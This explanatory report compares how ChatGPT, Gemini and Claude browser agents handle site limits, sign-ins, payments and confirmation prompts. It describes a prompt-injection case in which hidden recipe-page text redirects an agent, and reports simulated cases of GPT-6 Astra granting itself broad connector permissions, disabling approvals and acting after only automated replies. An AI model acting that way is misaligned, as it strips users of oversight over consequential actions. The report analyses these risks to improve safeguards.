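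An allowlist causes some inconvenience when the company forgets to include a site, but a blocklist would leave a forgotten site open to the agent. An allowlist takes longer to set up, though, and employees have to ask for each new site they need. Configuration changes can take up to 90 minutes to reach employees' computers, which is a long time when the company needs to block a compromised site.

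Microsoft's rules for conflicts are less clear than OpenAI's. According to Microsoft's *Browsing with Copilot Blocked URLs*, the most specific match decides, and blocklist entries take precedence over allowlist entries. In the earlier example, both rules keep Copilot out of payroll.example.com. They conflict if a company blocks example.com and allows rooms.example.com, because the allowlist entry is more specific. Perhaps blocklist entries take precedence only when both entries are equally specific, but Microsoft does not say so. An administrator who copies rules from OpenAI's product should test that they work the same way in Edge.

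Edge also ignores any path in a rule. An administrator who tries to block only example.com/payroll will block all of example.com. The same mistake in an allowlist would be more dangerous because it would open the whole site to an agent that needed only one page.

Microsoft's restrictions are looser for individual subscribers. As of August 2026, its *Browse with Copilot* listed adult and gambling sites as blocked and offered three levels of permission for the rest. At the Strict level, Copilot asks before it works on any site. At the recommended Balanced level, it asks only about unfamiliar or less common sites, and at the Light level it can act on most sites without asking. Copilot may also ask about a site that does not seem directly related to the task. Google's gating function runs a similar check for relevance, but Microsoft leaves the final decision to the user.

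### Where site and application limits fail

A permitted site can contain harmful text. Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks Copilot to order the ingredients listed on a recipe page, where hidden text directs Copilot to another site to collect sensitive information. The recipe site may be reputable, since the attacker could have posted the text in a comment. Microsoft's Balanced level seems particularly exposed to this because popular sites often let strangers post. Parker says Google's automated tests prioritize attacks through social media posts and advertisements, which can reach many users.

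Rules that allow or block whole sites cannot block the comments on a page without blocking the page. Hiding unrelated iframes helps with advertisements, which often come from another origin, but comments and product reviews are usually part of the page that the agent has to read.

These limits also block legitimate work. A lawyer for a film studio may want help collecting evidence from pirated-content sites, and someone preparing a tax return may need figures from a cryptocurrency application. Anthropic blocks both by default. A relevance test is more flexible, but it can also block sites the task needs. The grocer in the lasagne example might handle delivery through a company with an unfamiliar name, and a strict gating function could block that company's site. Parker expected Google to have to tune the system to reduce such unnecessary friction.

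Users who face too many refusals or prompts can often choose a looser setting. Someone tired of approving sites in the cloud browser can switch to "Always allow", which removes the protection on every site at once. Administrators can prevent some of this. OpenAI's enterprise product lets them limit an ordinary site approval to the agent's work on a single message or to one conversation, and stop employees from saving permanent approvals.

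A permitted application can open a forbidden one, as when a link in a mail program opens in Chrome. Hiding the Chrome window keeps Claude from seeing the page, but the browser has already sent a request to the website. Opening some links is enough to confirm a subscription or tell a sender that the email address is in use. If an injected instruction made the agent write a link containing private data and then click it, the data would already have been sent by the time the window was hidden.

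An agent may also be able to reach the same information through different tools, under different rules. OpenAI puts its site rules under the settings for Browser Use, which covers the built-in browser and the Chrome extension. It does not say that they also apply when the agent operates an ordinary browser as a desktop application through Computer Use. To keep the agent out of a site, an administrator should probably block other browsers in the application rules too.

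Connectors create a similar gap. Claude tries them before a browser, so if a company blocks the webmail site but leaves the mail connector on, Claude may still reach the mail. An auditor should start with the information that needs protection and test every tool that could reach it.

### When the website refuses the agent

Sometimes the agent cannot open a site because the site's owner blocks it. This may look like a provider's block, but changing the provider's settings will not lift it. OpenAI warns that a website may block the cloud browser even though the same page works normally in the user's own browser, and suggests opening the page there or trying another site. An owner may also forbid automated visitors in the terms of service without blocking them technically.

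Many sites try to block all automated traffic, including programs that copy content or test stolen passwords. To admit ChatGPT but block other programs, a site must be able to recognise it. A name in the request is not enough because any program can claim to be ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, as of August 2026, describes a system called Web Bot Auth that uses digital signatures to identify ChatGPT.

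OpenAI signs each request from the cloud browser with a secret key and adds a header naming chatgpt.com as the sender. It publishes the matching public key. The website's firewall fetches this key to verify the signature, which can't be forged without the secret key. The site's owner can then write a rule that admits verified requests from ChatGPT and keeps the defences against other automated traffic in place.

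Most owners don't need to build signature verification themselves. Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN, which sell protection against unwanted traffic, verify the signatures automatically, and the owner only has to set a rule. Vercel, a hosting company, lets the cloud browser through without any configuration. Several of these services still list the cloud browser under the names of OpenAI's discontinued products, ChatGPT agent and Operator. A site that blocked ChatGPT agent by name in 2025 may therefore now be blocking the cloud browser without its owner intending to.

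A valid signature shows that the request came from OpenAI's browser, but not whether the user wanted the visit or an injected instruction caused it, so a website that admits verified agents still has to protect its sensitive pages. The method described here also covers only the cloud browser. An agent in the user's own Chrome may be much harder to tell apart from a person.

When the agent cannot open a site, the site's logs can help identify the cause. If OpenAI or a company's administrator blocked the visit, the request should never have reached the site. If the site refused the request, it should appear in the site's server or firewall logs. If the refused request has no signature, OpenAI advises checking whether a proxy (an intermediate server that passes traffic along) has removed the headers that carry the signature.

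## Handing logins and payments to the user

Many tasks on a permitted site lead to a login form or a payment page. Providers usually involve the user at these points, even in products that otherwise let the agent work alone for long periods. Depending on the product, the user types the password or approves the use of a saved one, and confirms the payment or makes it personally.

Passwords need special care because they give lasting access. Someone who learns the password to a webmail account may be able to sign in from another computer months later and use the inbox to reset the passwords of other accounts. Payments need care because they are hard to reverse. A buyer who receives the wrong goods has to return them or dispute the charge, and money sent to a fraudster by bank transfer may be gone for good. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* ranked the agent's actions by how much harm they could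 do and how easily the user could undo them, using a shoe purchase as an example.

A password typed into the conversation is also at risk, because it becomes part of the text the model works from and an attacker can inject an instruction to send it elsewhere. In July 2025 tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent's model resisted 78% of the attacks in its visual browser that tried to steal data already in the conversation. The tests excluded the product's other defences, which might have stopped some of the remaining attacks. A model that never receives the password cannot leak it this way. Yet according to SiliconANGLE's *1Password brings secure credential access to Anthropic's Claude* (2026), until recently people who wanted an agent to sign in generally had to paste the password where the model could read it, or stop and sign in by hand each time.

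### How each product signs in

The discontinued ChatGPT agent had a takeover step, in which the agent stopped and the user operated the browser. When the agent reached a login page, it paused and the user chose "Take over browser" from a menu. The model saw web pages through screenshots, and OpenAI captured none while the user was in control, so the model did not see the password. Once the user handed the browser back, the agent tried to continue where it had stopped, although it sometimes had to restart the run or ask the user to take over again.

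Takeover lets the user do anything a person can do in a browser, including solving a captcha. However, the user must judge whether the login page is genuine, and may be less suspicious of it than usual after watching the agent find it. The user also had to finish the whole step before handing back control. If a password was still visible on the page, the agent's next screenshot would presumably have included it.

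OpenAI's current cloud browser replaces most of this with a secure sign-in form. Before the form appears, a separate model checks the sign-in request and where the user's information will go for signs of phishing (a fake page that collects passwords). The user can check the web address and a preview of the login page, or inspect the live website. The form then passes the login to the remote browser without showing it to the model, and OpenAI says ChatGPT does not store it.

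The phishing check depends on a model's judgement, so a convincing fake could get past it, and OpenAI's help page doesn't include an accuracy figure. The form also doesn't work everywhere. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a trial from August 2026, the day after OpenAI introduced the form. It worked on an iPhone for a site with a simple username and password, but the reviewer could not get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac. Apple's website for affiliate partners showed a captcha, so the reviewer had to take over the browser and solve several challenges. On other sites, the takeover screen froze or the login panel never appeared. OpenAI may have fixed some of these faults since, but in November it warned that the cloud browser might not support the sign-in step on every site.

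Takeover therefore remains the fallback, but the documentation gives the user less assurance about it. OpenAI mentions the phishing check only for the sign-in form. For ChatGPT agent, it also promised to stop taking screenshots during takeover, but its help page for the cloud browser doesn't repeat the promise. OpenAI may well have kept the same protection, but a user who has to enter a password during takeover can't confirm this from the page.

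Gemini asks the user for permission before Google Password Manager signs in to a site with a password already saved in Chrome. Google says Password Manager does not share the password with Gemini. The user can later review the permitted sites and delete any of them in Password Manager's settings, under "Gemini can sign in for you". Google describes these as sites that Gemini may sign in to automatically, so one approval appears to cover later visits.

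Logins work differently when the task moves off the user's computer. Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can use auto browse, may switch to a remote browser if the user turns the computer off before the task finishes. If a website requires a login in the remote browser, the task stops until the user takes over and signs in.

Claude can use 1Password, a separate company's password manager. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes a beta version for paying subscribers with Claude's desktop app on a Mac. 1Password explains the process in detail:

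1. Claude names the site it wants to sign in to and may add a short reason. 1Password treats both as unverified claims and uses them only to look for matching logins.
2. The 1Password desktop app shows the request to the user, who can approve it, choose a different login or refuse. The user confirms the choice with biometrics, such as a fingerprint.
3. Claude stops reading the page. 1Password's browser extension enters the login, but only if the page matches a website saved with it, and then submits the form.
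4. If the form goes through, the password has left the page before Claude looks again. If it fails, 1Password empties the fields first.

Claude receives the saved login's name, username and associated websites, but not the password or any one-time code. The extension also hides its buttons and suggestions in any tab Claude controls, so that an agent misled by a web page cannot click on a login the user never approved.

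1Password seems to require approval more often than Google does. Each approval covers only one agent session. The extension keeps an approved login encrypted in memory until the task ends or the browser closes, for at most nine hours. This is safer when the user wants to give access only once, but it makes unattended work difficult because someone has to be at the Mac to approve each request.

Ordinary program code compares the web addresses in step 3, which makes the comparison a useful addition to the judgement of a model or a person. If the user has saved a login for northpower.example and a fake page appears at north-power.example, 1Password will not enter the password on the fake page, even if the two pages look identical. The comparison cannot help when someone opens a new account, because there is no saved address yet.

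1Password verifies the Claude app when the user first connects the two, but then relies on the app to report its sessions accurately. An attacker who already controls the Mac may also be able to interfere with the protections. Both risks are much narrower than that of pasting a password into a chat.

### What a hidden password does not protect

Hiding the password does not limit what the agent does once it has signed in. 1Password says its guarantees cover how it stores, releases and enters the login, and it leaves the agent's behaviour on the website to the agent product's safeguards.

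After checking a user's password, a website usually sends the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the signed-in session. The browser returns the cookie with every later request, and the site treats those requests as coming from the account holder, without requiring the password again until the session expires. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the cookie is enough to open the account without the password or the second factor.

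If a user signs the agent in to an electricity account to find last month's bill, the same session may also let it change the tariff, replace the contact email address or read the bank details on file. Some sites ask for the password again before the most sensitive changes. Hiding the password from the agent helps there because the agent can't supply it alone, but the website decides which changes require it.

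OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent against attacks of this kind, in which the agent would have had to fetch the sensitive information before sending it to the attacker. The model resisted 67% of them, compared with 75% for the older Operator o3. Again, OpenAI tested only the model. Keeping a password out of the conversation protects the password, but an agent that is already signed in can fetch the account's contents without it.

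OpenAI added watch mode to these defences when ChatGPT agent was signed in to an email or bank account. The help page for the cloud browser mentions nothing similar, and OpenAI presents it as an advantage that the browser can keep working after the user leaves. The browser pauses when it needs information, a login or a confirmation, but an agent reading private messages may need none of these.

### Ending a signed-in session

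The cloud browser keeps its cookies for later tasks. The MacStories reviewer signed in to two sites on an iPhone and could then use both sessions from a Mac.

To sign the cloud browser out, the user opens Settings, selects "Cloud browser", and then selects "Cookies" under "Browser data". The user can then clear the data for one site or all sites. ChatGPT agent's cookies also persisted, and OpenAI told users to sign out of websites and remove the cookies through ChatGPT's data controls.

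Many sites have a setting that signs an account out on every device, which should also end the cloud browser's session. Notebookcheck's claim that people cannot sign the cloud browser out from the website itself is therefore probably too strong. If the user suspects that someone has copied the cookie, signing out everywhere is better than clearing it. Clearing removes the cookie only from the cloud browser, and the website may continue to accept a copy until the session expires.

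An agent in the user's own browser shares the user's sessions, so clearing its cookies would sign the user out. Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. The profile has its own cookies, so Claude starts without those logins and the user stays signed in elsewhere.

An agent may stay signed in to a website after it loses permission to use the saved password. Google lets users remove a site from the list of those Gemini may sign in to, but doesn't say that this closes a session already open. Anthropic says that Claude's access through 1Password ends with the task, but this refers to the login that 1Password released. Neither Anthropic nor 1Password says that Claude also signs out of the website, and Chrome will normally keep the cookie.

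### Who completes the payment

Claude in Chrome has the strictest rule for payments, because Anthropic bans it from making purchases or handling card data. Users can have Claude compare products but have to buy the products themselves. The 1Password integration likewise supplies logins and one-time codes but not credit cards.

Keeping card numbers from an agent does little to prevent purchases on a site that already has a card on file, because a single click on "Buy now" can complete the order. On such a site, the more important restriction is the ban on making the purchase itself.

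Google lets Gemini prepare a purchase and then asks the user to finalise it. In an example from Parker, the agent finds a T-shirt and puts it in the cart, but stops at the payment page and offers a button for taking over the task. Google says only that Gemini "may ask" the user to take over, and it lists placing an order without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes. In Parker's description, the agent could either get permission to pay or leave the payment to the user, which is a looser rule than the one on the current help page.

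ChatGPT's cloud browser can make a payment itself after the user confirms in the chat. This saves the user a step but depends on ChatGPT detecting that the next click will spend money. OpenAI tells users never to paste payment details into the conversation, but it describes the secure form only for usernames, passwords and security codes. It does not explain how a card number reaches the payment page. If the merchant has no card on file, the user probably has to take over and type the number.

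OpenAI has a more developed method, called ChatGPT Wallet, for dots. Dots are always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer, introduced in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), a Filipino edition of the release notes, describes how Wallet works. The user saves a card once. Before a dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and chosen card, and authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Wallet then gives the checkout a substitute payment credential, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real card details. In November 2026, OpenAI was gradually releasing Wallet to adult Pro subscribers in the United States with an eligible American card.

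A substitute credential that works only in limited circumstances can be much less useful to a thief than a card number. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reported in June that OpenAI and Visa planned card credentials tied to a specific agent. In its description of Wallet, OpenAI does not mention Visa or say whether the substitute credential works only for one agent or one purchase.

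Approving a purchase in Wallet gives the user more control than approving a login. The purchase request shows what the agent will buy and for how much, while a login request shows the site but not what the agent will do there. The fingerprint scan also makes it harder for an agent to approve its own purchase, because it can click buttons but can't provide a fingerprint. According to Fortune (2026), Visa expects most purchases by agents to need the consumer's approval at first, because people will take time to trust agents with their shopping.

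### Switching electricity supplier

The differences are clearest in a task that needs both a login and a payment. Suppose a user finds a cheaper electricity tariff and asks the agent to switch. The new supplier requires an account, a home address, acceptance of its terms and a deposit.

The table covers the cloud browser's default settings as of November 2026 and Google's rules for auto browse as of August. For Claude in Chrome, it covers the automatic mode, based on Anthropic's documentation from August and November. "Silent" means the provider states no specific rule for that step.

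| Step | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Gemini's auto browse | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the supplier's site | Asks | Acts, once the user has started the task | Acts, except on sites that always need approval |
| Create an account | Silent; may ask, as an account commitment | Hands over | Refuses |
| Or sign in to an existing account | Hands over, through the secure form | Asks, then Password Manager signs in | Asks through 1Password, if the user has connected it |
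| Enter the home address | Silent on addresses; fills in forms generally | Acts, but asks before submitting the form | Silent on addresses; may ask, as sensitive information |
| Accept the terms | Asks, as a legal commitment | Hands over | Silent; may ask, as an authorisation |
| Pay the deposit | Asks; silent on how card details are entered | Hands over | Refuses |

With ChatGPT, the user first approves the new site. If they already have an account with the supplier, the sign-in form comes next, and ChatGPT can then fill in the address. It should stop again before accepting the terms and before paying. The process is harder to predict for a new customer, because OpenAI says ChatGPT asks before making an "account" commitment but doesn't say whether opening an account counts as one, or who chooses the new password. If ChatGPT created and typed the password, the model would have access to what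 the secure form is supposed to hide.

Gemini proposes a plan, which the user approves by clicking "Start Task". The user takes over to create the account, then hands the task back so that Gemini can enter the address. After confirming that form, the user takes over again to accept the terms and pay the deposit. Gemini saves the user some searching and typing, but the user has to be available for most of the process.

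Claude cannot create an account for a new customer. Once the user has created one, Claude can enter the address, but the user has to pay the deposit. It is unclear how Claude handles the terms that come between those two steps. Anthropic requires explicit permission for "granting authorizations", which could include agreeing to a contract but might only mean giving another program access to an account.

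This uncertainty matters because accepting the terms may commit the user to far more money than the initial payment. If the deposit is £50 and the tariff costs about £100 a month for a fixed year, accepting the terms commits the user to roughly £1,200, unless leaving early costs less. A rule that stops the agent only at the payment page protects only the £50 deposit.

Websites also combine steps that the providers treat separately. A single button may create the account and accept the terms, and the last button may accept the contract and authorise monthly payments from the user's bank account. Under Google's rules, the user would press both buttons. Claude should refuse to press the first because it creates an account. Whether it should refuse the second is less certain, since pressing it may not move any money that day, and Anthropic does not say whether authorising future payments counts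 as a financial transaction.

### What the user still has to check

Taking over at the last step does not correct mistakes the agent made earlier. The payment page may show the deposit but not the meter number or the tariff the agent selected several pages earlier, so someone who checks only the amount could pay the right deposit for the wrong contract. Before paying or approving a payment, the user should go back to the order summary and check the address, meter number, price, contract length and exit fee. The user should also check whether the payment will repeat.

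At a login page, the user should check the full web address and consider whether the task needs that account. A request to sign in to webmail during the electricity switch may be legitimate, because the supplier could have emailed a verification code, but it could also come from an instruction planted on a comparison site. The reason Claude gives for a 1Password request is weak evidence either way, since an injection that misled the model could also have shaped the reason.

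Claude's screenshots capture everything visible in the tabs it is working in and become part of the conversation. If the supplier's last page shows a full bank account number, the user should leave that page before returning control to the agent.

Afterwards, the user should look for a confirmation from the supplier, because an agent can wrongly report that it has finished, and OpenAI warns that approving a Wallet purchase does not by itself confirm the order. The user can then sign the agent out, since someone who switches supplier once a year has no reason to leave it signed in.

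## Deciding which actions need the user's confirmation

Most of an agent's actions, such as sending messages, moving appointments, editing documents and submitting forms, don't involve a password or payment. The provider has to decide which of these need a confirmation prompt, where the agent proposes an action and carries it out only if the user approves. More prompts give the user more chances to catch mistakes, but if there are too many, the agent saves little time and the user may stop reading the prompts.

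### Choosing the actions

When OpenAI designed Operator, it applied its tests of severity and reversibility both to the user's goals and to the steps the model takes to reach them. In its example of buying shoes, a bad search does almost no harm, so OpenAI put the safeguard on placing the order. It judged some goals, such as trading stocks, too risky even with a confirmation and blocked them.

Providers now also consider whether an action commits the user to something, such as a booking with a cancellation fee, or reveals private data, which cannot be undone. They differ in how they combine these tests.

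Google says Gemini "aims to ask" before it starts a task, sends a communication, modifies the user's data, submits a web form, schedules an event or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health data. Under OpenAI's general principle, ChatGPT's cloud browser should ask before an action that could be hard to reverse or could create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. Anthropic has a short list of protected actions that still need approval even after the user has chosen "Always allow actions on this site".

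| Action | Gemini's auto browse, July 2026 | ChatGPT's cloud browser, November 2026 | Claude in Chrome on an always-allowed site, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message | Asks | Asks if it is hard to reverse or creates a commitment | Not on the list |
| Enter sensitive information | Asks before submitting the form | Not mentioned | Asks |
| Schedule an event | Asks | Asks if it creates a commitment | Not on the list |
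| Change the user's data | Asks | Asks if the change is hard to reverse | Permanent deletion prohibited; other changes not on the list |
| Download a file | Not on the list | Not mentioned | Asks |
| Grant an authorisation | Not on the list | Asks if it creates a commitment | Asks |

An auditor can test Google's rule directly by asking Gemini to send a message and seeing whether it stops to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's principle also covers actions that nobody thought to list, but the model has to judge each case. For example, every sent email is hard to reverse, but few people would want to confirm a one-word reply.

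Anthropic's list does not include sending a message, so a user who always allows actions on a webmail site may have let Claude send mail there without asking.

The agents also ask for confirmation at different points when private data is involved. Claude asks before it types sensitive information into a page, while Gemini asks before it submits the form. Claude's rule is safer, because a web page can read what someone types and send it to a server before anyone presses Submit. OpenAI's wording does not mention private data, so the model has to recognize for itself that revealing it is hard to reverse and therefore needs confirmation.

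Operator's early mistakes are useful for checking these rules. In January 2025, OpenAI ran the model without its safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe. The model sent an email to the wrong recipient, twice wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk, put a wrong item in a food delivery order, and set a medication reminder for the wrong date.

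All three current products have a rule that should stop the food order. Gemini hands the payment to the user, ChatGPT asks for confirmation, and Claude is not allowed to make purchases. The medication reminder is harder to catch. The user can correct a calendar entry in seconds, and it commits them to nothing, so a rule about reversibility or commitments might not lead to a prompt. But the user could miss a dose if they don't notice the wrong date in time. Google's rule on scheduling events would probably cover the reminder.

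The label errors show that the number of items affected can matter as much as the type of action. Restoring a label on one email is easy, but restoring labels on thousands could take hours.

A sample of 100 prompts is also small. Five serious errors are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

### How much one approval covers

Suppose a user asks the agent to email twelve club members about a change of venue. The user could approve each email, approve all activity on the webmail site, approve a plan before the agent starts, or rely on an approval saved weeks ago.

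Approving each action separately gives the user the closest control, but the user may miss what the steps add up to. For example, copying a phone number from one page and filling in a box on another each look harmless, but together they may give the number to a stranger. A long series of nearly identical prompts also makes it easy to miss an error in one of them, such as a wrong address.

Approving a website removes most of these prompts, but what the approval covers depends on the product. In ChatGPT, it only lets the agent open the site, while in Claude it also covers most actions there. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude could therefore allow more than they intend.

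A plan lets the user approve the whole task at once. In the older version of its side panel, Claude drafts plans that set out its approach and the websites it may use. Google's plan is looser because Gemini still chooses the sites and may share personal information with them. Google tells the user to check that Gemini has understood the request, the page and any personal information.

The user sees a plan before the agent has read most of the web pages, so text planted in the unread pages can't have influenced it. But many details aren't known yet. For example, a plan to email the club's members can't show that the agent will later pick up an out-of-date address. In Anthropic's newer side panel, Claude starts work without drafting a plan, though it may ask a question or two first.

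A saved approval remains in effect even if the website has since added new features or the user has forgotten giving it. Claude's extension settings list the sites that the user always allows, and the user can revoke any of these approvals there.

OpenAI tested how well dots, its always-on agents, keep track of changing permissions. It altered the environment partway through each of 49 tasks, for example by revoking a permission. The agent adapted correctly in 45 tasks, including all 17 in which OpenAI explicitly changed a permission. The four failures involved some ambiguity about what the agent was allowed to do.

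Another test was harder because the agent had to work out the limits for itself. OpenAI gave it a task, then five or ten related ones, then a final task, and often changed what the agent was authorised to do without the user saying so. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe violations, but the results suggest that approval for one task is safest if it ends with that task.

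An agent can also decide for itself how much an approval covers. In a simulation based on coding tasks inside OpenAI, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes under certain conditions. Astra enabled every action in the helper's chat, source-control and task-system connections, and turned off approval for individual actions without asking. This removed a confirmation from every later run of the helper. Behaviour this serious was rare, flagged 34 times in 54,218 simulated tasks.

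### How often the agent asks

OpenAI uses confirmation recall to measure whether the agent follows confirmation rules. This is the share of actions requiring confirmation for which the agent asked the user to confirm.

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action and reported an average confirmation recall of 92% in January 2025. It also said that confirmations accounted for most of a roughly 90% reduction in risk from the model's mistakes, but did not explain how it calculated the reduction. According to OpenAI (2025), the o3 model that replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model that May had extra training on when to confirm and when to refuse. This seems to have made little difference to recall, which OpenAI reported in July 2025 as 92.1% for the o3 version and 90.8% for the GPT-4o version.

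ChatGPT agent scored 91.0% in the same comparison. OpenAI called this an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were false negatives, presumably cases in which the agent did ask but the test failed to count it. Recall was higher for critical actions, at 100.0% for financial transactions and editing permissions and 99.9% for high-stakes communications. OpenAI also manually tested eight tasks in which the agent might easily have shared sensitive data by mistake, and it never shared any without confirmation. That is encouraging, but eight successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%.

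An agent with a recall of 91% will often miss at least one confirmation in a long task. If a task contains five consequential actions and the agent has an independent 91% chance of asking about each, it will ask about all five in about 62% of such tasks (0.91⁵) and miss at least one in the other 38%.

The failures are probably not independent. An agent that skips one confirmation because it has misread the rules may skip the next four for the same reason, and one that gets approval for a first email may treat that approval as covering the rest. If the failures always occurred together, only 9% of tasks would contain any, but every action in those tasks would go unconfirmed. If no task ever contained more than one failure, 45% of tasks would contain one. The 38% figure is also based on a single failure rate for all actions, so it is too high for a task made up mainly of payments and too low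 for one made up of the actions that the agent handles worst.

An unconfirmed action does no harm if it is the one the user wanted, but a misunderstanding can cause an agent both to take the wrong action and to skip the confirmation. For example, an agent that mistakes a Send button for one that saves a draft will send the email too early without asking, because saving a draft would not need confirmation.

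These figures are for products that no longer exist. The most recent such scores come from OpenAI's July 2026 safety report for GPT-5.6, which compares several OpenAI models.

| Confirmation score during computer use | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes communications | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
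| General confirmations | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

OpenAI doesn't describe the test or define the score, but it is presumably recall. If so, agents still miss about one in fourteen general confirmations, roughly the same as in 2025. The small fall for financial transactions matters more, because at 0.98 the agent would make at least one unconfirmed payment in about a third of all sets of twenty payments, again assuming errors are independent. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, scored 1.00, so larger models don't necessarily ask more reliably.

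An agent that asked for confirmation before every click would score 100% on recall, so a perfect score would not prove that the prompts were good. A provider should also report how many of the prompts were unnecessary.

Recall also doesn't show whether the agent waits for a real answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI on difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation. OpenAI reports that Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission to take certain actions, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases, its reasoning showed that it knew the messages were automated. The test was very different from ordinary web browsing, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. But the result shows why software should hold an action until the user has pressed a button, instead of letting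 the model interpret a reply.

In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, the written confirmation policy greatly reduced unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its effect on other types of harm was mixed.

| Outcome, September 2026 | Sol without the policy | Sol with it | Astra without the policy | Astra with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Sending data where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
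| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the policy, Sol's data leaks fell by a little more than a third, much less than its unauthorised transactions did. Astra's leaks did not fall, although the difference between 4.3% and 4.5% could be chance. One likely reason is that a purchase has an obvious last step and a leak may not. The agent can disclose something in a search box, a calendar invitation or the third paragraph of a message that the user did want to send. Confirmation prompts therefore protect private data less well than they protect money.

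OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots, partly because they start work without being asked each time. Early testers found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and sought confirmation. After OpenAI revised the policy, dots handled the retested scenarios properly, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission. However, the policy is an instruction, so it works only if the model follows it.

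### Watch mode

Operator's watch mode applied on certain sites, such as email services, whether or not the agent recognised an action as risky. It stopped the agent automatically when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task on returning. OpenAI kept watch mode for ChatGPT agent, where it stayed on for the rest of the run once a sensitive site had triggered it.

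Watch mode made up for some missed confirmations. If the agent failed to ask before sending an email, someone was supposed to be there to stop it. Watch mode could also cover harms with no clear moment to ask for confirmation, such as an agent opening one private message after another.

The software could detect only whether the user was active and had the conversation open, not whether they were following what the agent did. A person talking on the phone might leave the window in view and touch the mouse occasionally. Even an attentive user would have to understand each step and react before the next click, whereas a confirmation prompt stops the agent until the user answers. The user also cannot see an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a page, and might notice only its effects.

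OpenAI tested the final version of Operator's model on 31 prompt injection scenarios, and a manual review found only one truly concerning result. OpenAI noted that a separate monitor caught this attack in testing and that watch mode also covered it. But watch mode's protection depended on the user noticing the attack in time, and OpenAI did not report testing whether users would.

Watch mode also removed much of the reason to use an agent. A user who has to watch the agent sort an inbox for twenty minutes might prefer to do it themselves. OpenAI's current cloud browser instead lets the agent work unattended. Google still calls monitoring the most important protection for users of auto browse, and tells them to watch especially closely on financial, legal and medical sites. It describes no mechanism that pauses the task when they look away.

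### Whether users read the prompts

The main objection to confirmation prompts is that people approve them without reading. A user who has approved fifty correct actions has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. In OpenAI's early test of Operator, one task in twenty went seriously wrong. At that rate, with one prompt per task, the user is asked to confirm about nineteen correct actions for every wrong one. A more accurate agent makes the problem worse, because the user gets less practice in spotting errors.

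Users can also face many prompts. Google allows Ultra subscribers up to 200 auto browse requests a day, and each one starts with a plan for the user to review. At ten seconds each, reviewing 200 plans would take about 33 minutes, not counting any later prompts about emails or forms. Few people are likely to use the full allowance, but someone who did would have a strong incentive to approve the plans without reading them.

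An attacker might be able to increase the number of confirmation requests. In a test of dots, OpenAI sent each agent 500 emails, 166 of them attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded in 100 runs. In the runs that OpenAI inspected, dots often held back from risky actions and notified or asked the user. That is the right response to one suspicious email, but a user who received dozens of such questions might eventually approve one just to clear the list.

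The share of prompts that users decline and the share of errors they notice when prompted would show how serious the problem is. OpenAI's confirmation tests provide neither figure because they measure whether the agent asks, not what the user does next. The help pages where Anthropic and Google describe their prompts do not include these figures either, so it is uncertain how many mistakes the prompts in these products prevent.

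OpenAI's estimate that confirmations reduce Operator's risk by 90% is close to the 92% recall, roughly as one would expect if users caught nearly every error shown to them. If they caught only half, the same recall would prevent about 46% of the harm.

Providers regard unnecessary prompts as a fault. In its safety report for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI includes requests for unnecessary confirmation among the deceptive behaviours it tracks, having found them in GPT-5.1 Thinking. It may class them as deceptive because a model can put off work by asking for permission it does not need. OpenAI's guidance for developers warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, and may stop when the user expects it to carry on. Google lists needless requests for the user to take over among Gemini's possible mistakes. In Claude's newer side panel, the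 default mode replaces many prompts with automatic approval. These examples do not prove that users approve prompts without reading them, since providers would want fewer interruptions even if everyone read carefully.

Defenders of confirmations reply that providers should require fewer of them, at the points where a mistake would do the most harm. This seems right in principle. Agents already ask most reliably about payments and high-stakes messages, so dropping minor prompts would keep the most reliable ones and make them more noticeable.

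However, a provider that asked for confirmation only when money or important messages were involved would let the wrongly dated medication reminder through, because it would not look like a high-stakes action. It is also unclear how few prompts there must be for people to read them.

To test whether users read confirmation prompts, a provider could ask volunteers to use an agent on test accounts, replace the correct recipient or amount in a small share of prompts, and count how many people decline. Giving some volunteers five prompts a day and others fifty would show how much attention falls as prompts become more frequent. The volunteers should not know which errors to look for, because people who expect a wrong address will check addresses more carefully than usual.

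### What a useful prompt shows

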